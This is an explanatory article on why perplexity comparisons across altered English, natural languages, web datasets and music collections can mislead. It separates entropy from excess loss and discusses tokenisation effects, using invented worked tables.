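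These changes are not reversible. English speakers usually put numbers before adjectives, as in "five beautiful days", but they also say "a beautiful five days". Fixing the order removes this distinction and the uncertainty about which order will come next. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rearranged text may have lower entropy, so a model could have a lower perplexity on it without having learned it better. Even the version that fixed the usual English order had a slightly lower perplexity than ordinary English, which supports this explanation.

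A second test gave a different result. It used pairs of sentences that differed only in the word order within noun phrases, and measured whether each model gave a higher probability to the order it was trained on. Models trained on either of the two unattested orders did so less reliably than models trained on natural text. This test compares probabilities for the same words under the same model, so it is less sensitive to differences in total entropy than a comparison of average perplexities.

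### Do larger models close the gap?

GPT-2 Small has just over 100 million parameters, so its difficulties might disappear in larger models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on many of the same altered versions of English. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was on each altered version than on the matching English text.

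| Version | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Alternate tokens | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Order fixed by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |

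Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the alteration preserves meaning, and that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. The gaps relative to English are small for partial reversal and displaced markers, but the largest model's perplexity was still 17% higher than on English when the order was fixed by length.

These models differ in earlier training as well as size. The Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, compared with at most a few billion for GPT-2. They could already predict ordinary English well, so they mainly had to learn how the shuffle rearranged it. The Qwen models all had the same amount of earlier training, and their gap for orders fixed by length stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. Earlier training may therefore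 explain more of the improvement over GPT-2 than size does.

The percentages may be unreliable. When ten different tokens are randomly ordered, the order alone adds about 2.2 bits of uncertainty per token. Yet the largest model's perplexity on randomly shuffled text was 3.44, or only 1.8 bits per token. The average probably includes many very short sentences or tokens that are trivial to predict, which would make all the gaps look smaller, perhaps by different amounts in different model families.

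Only the random version showed no sign of becoming easier relative to English. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the loss of meaning, but their classification can't separate the effect of meaning from that of entropy. All the alterations they count as preserving meaning are reversible in principle and leave the entropy roughly unchanged, while the random shuffle destroys information about the original order and adds entropy that no model, however large, can remove. The gap can even widen as larger models get better at predicting English word order, because the random version has no word order to learn.

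### Comparing natural languages

Differences between real languages are harder to interpret. When Yang and colleagues compared all their languages at once, some natural languages had higher perplexities than altered versions of others. For example, GPT-2 did worse on Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English shuffled in groups of three tokens. A classifier that used only the perplexities to separate natural from altered languages reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

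This overlap is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each language. The texts were translations of one another, which controls for content, but each language had its own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokeniser produces. The table shows an invented case in which four models each have a total loss of 60 bits on the same message, written in different ways.

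| Version of the message | Tokens | Characters | Bytes | Perplexity | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin script, long tokens | 15 | 60 | 60 | 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Latin script, short tokens | 30 | 60 | 60 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Arabic script | 20 | 50 | 100 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Chinese script | 15 | 20 | 60 | 16 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The models predict the whole message equally well, but their perplexities range from 4 to 16. Measuring loss per character or per byte removes the effect of the tokeniser, but these units also differ between languages. A Chinese character typically carries more information than a letter. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. Comparing total loss on translations of the same text avoids these problems, but the translations may still differ in entropy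 because speakers must specify different things in different languages.

The same choices affect training as well as measurement. The review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most performance gaps between languages come from how developers design and train the models. If a tokeniser breaks words into many fragments, the same number of training tokens contains less text. Fragments that cut across meaningful parts of words also make it harder for the model to learn what related words have in common. When many dissimilar languages share one model's parameters, learning one can interfere with learning another.

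In a 2018 comparison of 21 languages, Cotterell and others found that models did worse on languages with many word forms. According to the review, later studies found a much weaker relationship once they controlled for tokenisation or for how much text the models had effectively seen. This is good evidence that design choices such as tokenisation explain part of the gap. It doesn't show that all languages are equally learnable, because any remaining gap could reflect either entropy or excess loss.

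Mayer Martins and colleagues also looked for properties of the ten European languages that predict a model's loss. Whether a language has free word order, like Czech and Finnish, or fixed word order, like English and French, did not predict how much shuffling hurt the models. Measures of vocabulary were better predictors. The most important was coverage, the share of a text that its most common words or tokens make up. In languages with higher coverage, a model sees each common word more often, which fits the evidence that frequency speeds learning.

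A statistical model using these measures could predict the loss for a language it had not seen. At a given degree of shuffling, it explained 79% of the variation between languages on average. But this result comes from only ten languages and a set of measures that overlap heavily, and the researchers present the results as associations. Some of the measures also describe how the tokeniser divides words. Because the loss is averaged per token, these measures may partly predict token size rather than how well the models learned.

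### Formatting in web pages and styles in music

Researchers sometimes suggest that one dataset has a lower perplexity than another because its format is more regular. In *SWEb*, Norlund, Isbister and colleagues (2024) suggested this about two collections of Scandinavian web text. They processed the same web pages with their own method, which keeps headings, lists and other formatting as Markdown symbols, and with the existing FineWeb method, which produces plain text. They then trained a 1.82-billion-parameter model on each collection.

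The model trained on SWEb had a lower perplexity on new SWEb text than the other model had on new FineWeb text. Norlund and colleagues suggest that formatting symbols may be easier to predict than words, but did not test this. The effect could be large. Suppose a model has a loss of 4 bits per token on plain text, which is a perplexity of 16. If a fifth of the tokens are formatting symbols with a loss of 0.5 bits each, the average loss falls to 3.3 bits and the perplexity to about 9.8, even though the model predicts the words no better. Average excess loss would also fall if the symbols had less excess loss than the words, so even excess loss can mislead when datasets contain different kinds of token.

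The collections also differed in size. SWEb had 25.2 billion tokens from 32.3 million pages, and FineWeb had 15.8 billion from 19.2 million, so the FineWeb model went through its data about 1.6 times while the SWEb model went through its data once. The two models did about equally well on a Swedish sentence-completion test, so this test gives no evidence that the lower perplexity came with better knowledge of Swedish. Researchers could test the formatting explanation by measuring the loss on symbols and words separately, then removing the symbols from SWEb and training a new model on the same pages.

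The same problem arises with music. *Generative AI for Music and Audio* (Dong, 2024) compares the log-perplexities of several models across collections of written music, and plots those of an LSTM against the size of each collection. Such collections can differ in musical style as well as size. If a model has a low perplexity on a collection of similar hymns, perplexity alone can't show whether their repeated patterns helped it learn or each next note was less uncertain from the start.

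### A worked comparison of two datasets

Suppose the model that did better on recipes than on letters trained for the same number of steps on each dataset, and that the datasets contain the same number of tokens from the same tokeniser. Its loss on new text is 3 bits per token for recipes and 4 bits for letters, so the perplexities are 8 and 16. The table shows two invented situations that would both produce these measurements.

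| Situation | Dataset | Loss | Perplexity | Entropy | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Recipes | 3.0 | 8 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| First | Letters | 4.0 | 16 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | Recipes | 3.0 | 8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | Letters | 4.0 | 16 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

In the first situation, the model has learned the recipes better. About half of the difference in loss comes from the recipes' lower entropy, and the other half comes from the model getting closer to the lowest possible loss.

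In the second situation, the recipes are even more regular, but the model has learned them less well than the letters. This could happen if every quantity in a recipe depends on the number of servings given at the top. This rule would make the quantities almost completely predictable, which lowers the entropy, but a model that can't do the multiplication would still have a high loss on them. The letters are less predictable, but the model has learned most of the patterns in them. Someone who saw only the perplexities would draw the same conclusion in both situations, and it would be wrong in the second.

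Even in the first situation, regularity may not have caused the better learning. The recipes might also have a smaller vocabulary or shorter sentences. Researchers could test the effect of word order, without knowing the entropy, by rearranging the words within each recipe sentence by a fixed, reversible rule and training a new model on the result. This shuffle wouldn't change the entropy, the vocabulary or the sentence lengths. If the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.4 bits, all of the extra 0.4 bits is excess loss, and the original word order must have helped the model learn. If the loss stays at 3.0, the model must have learned the recipes better because of something the shuffle left unchanged, such as their vocabulary.
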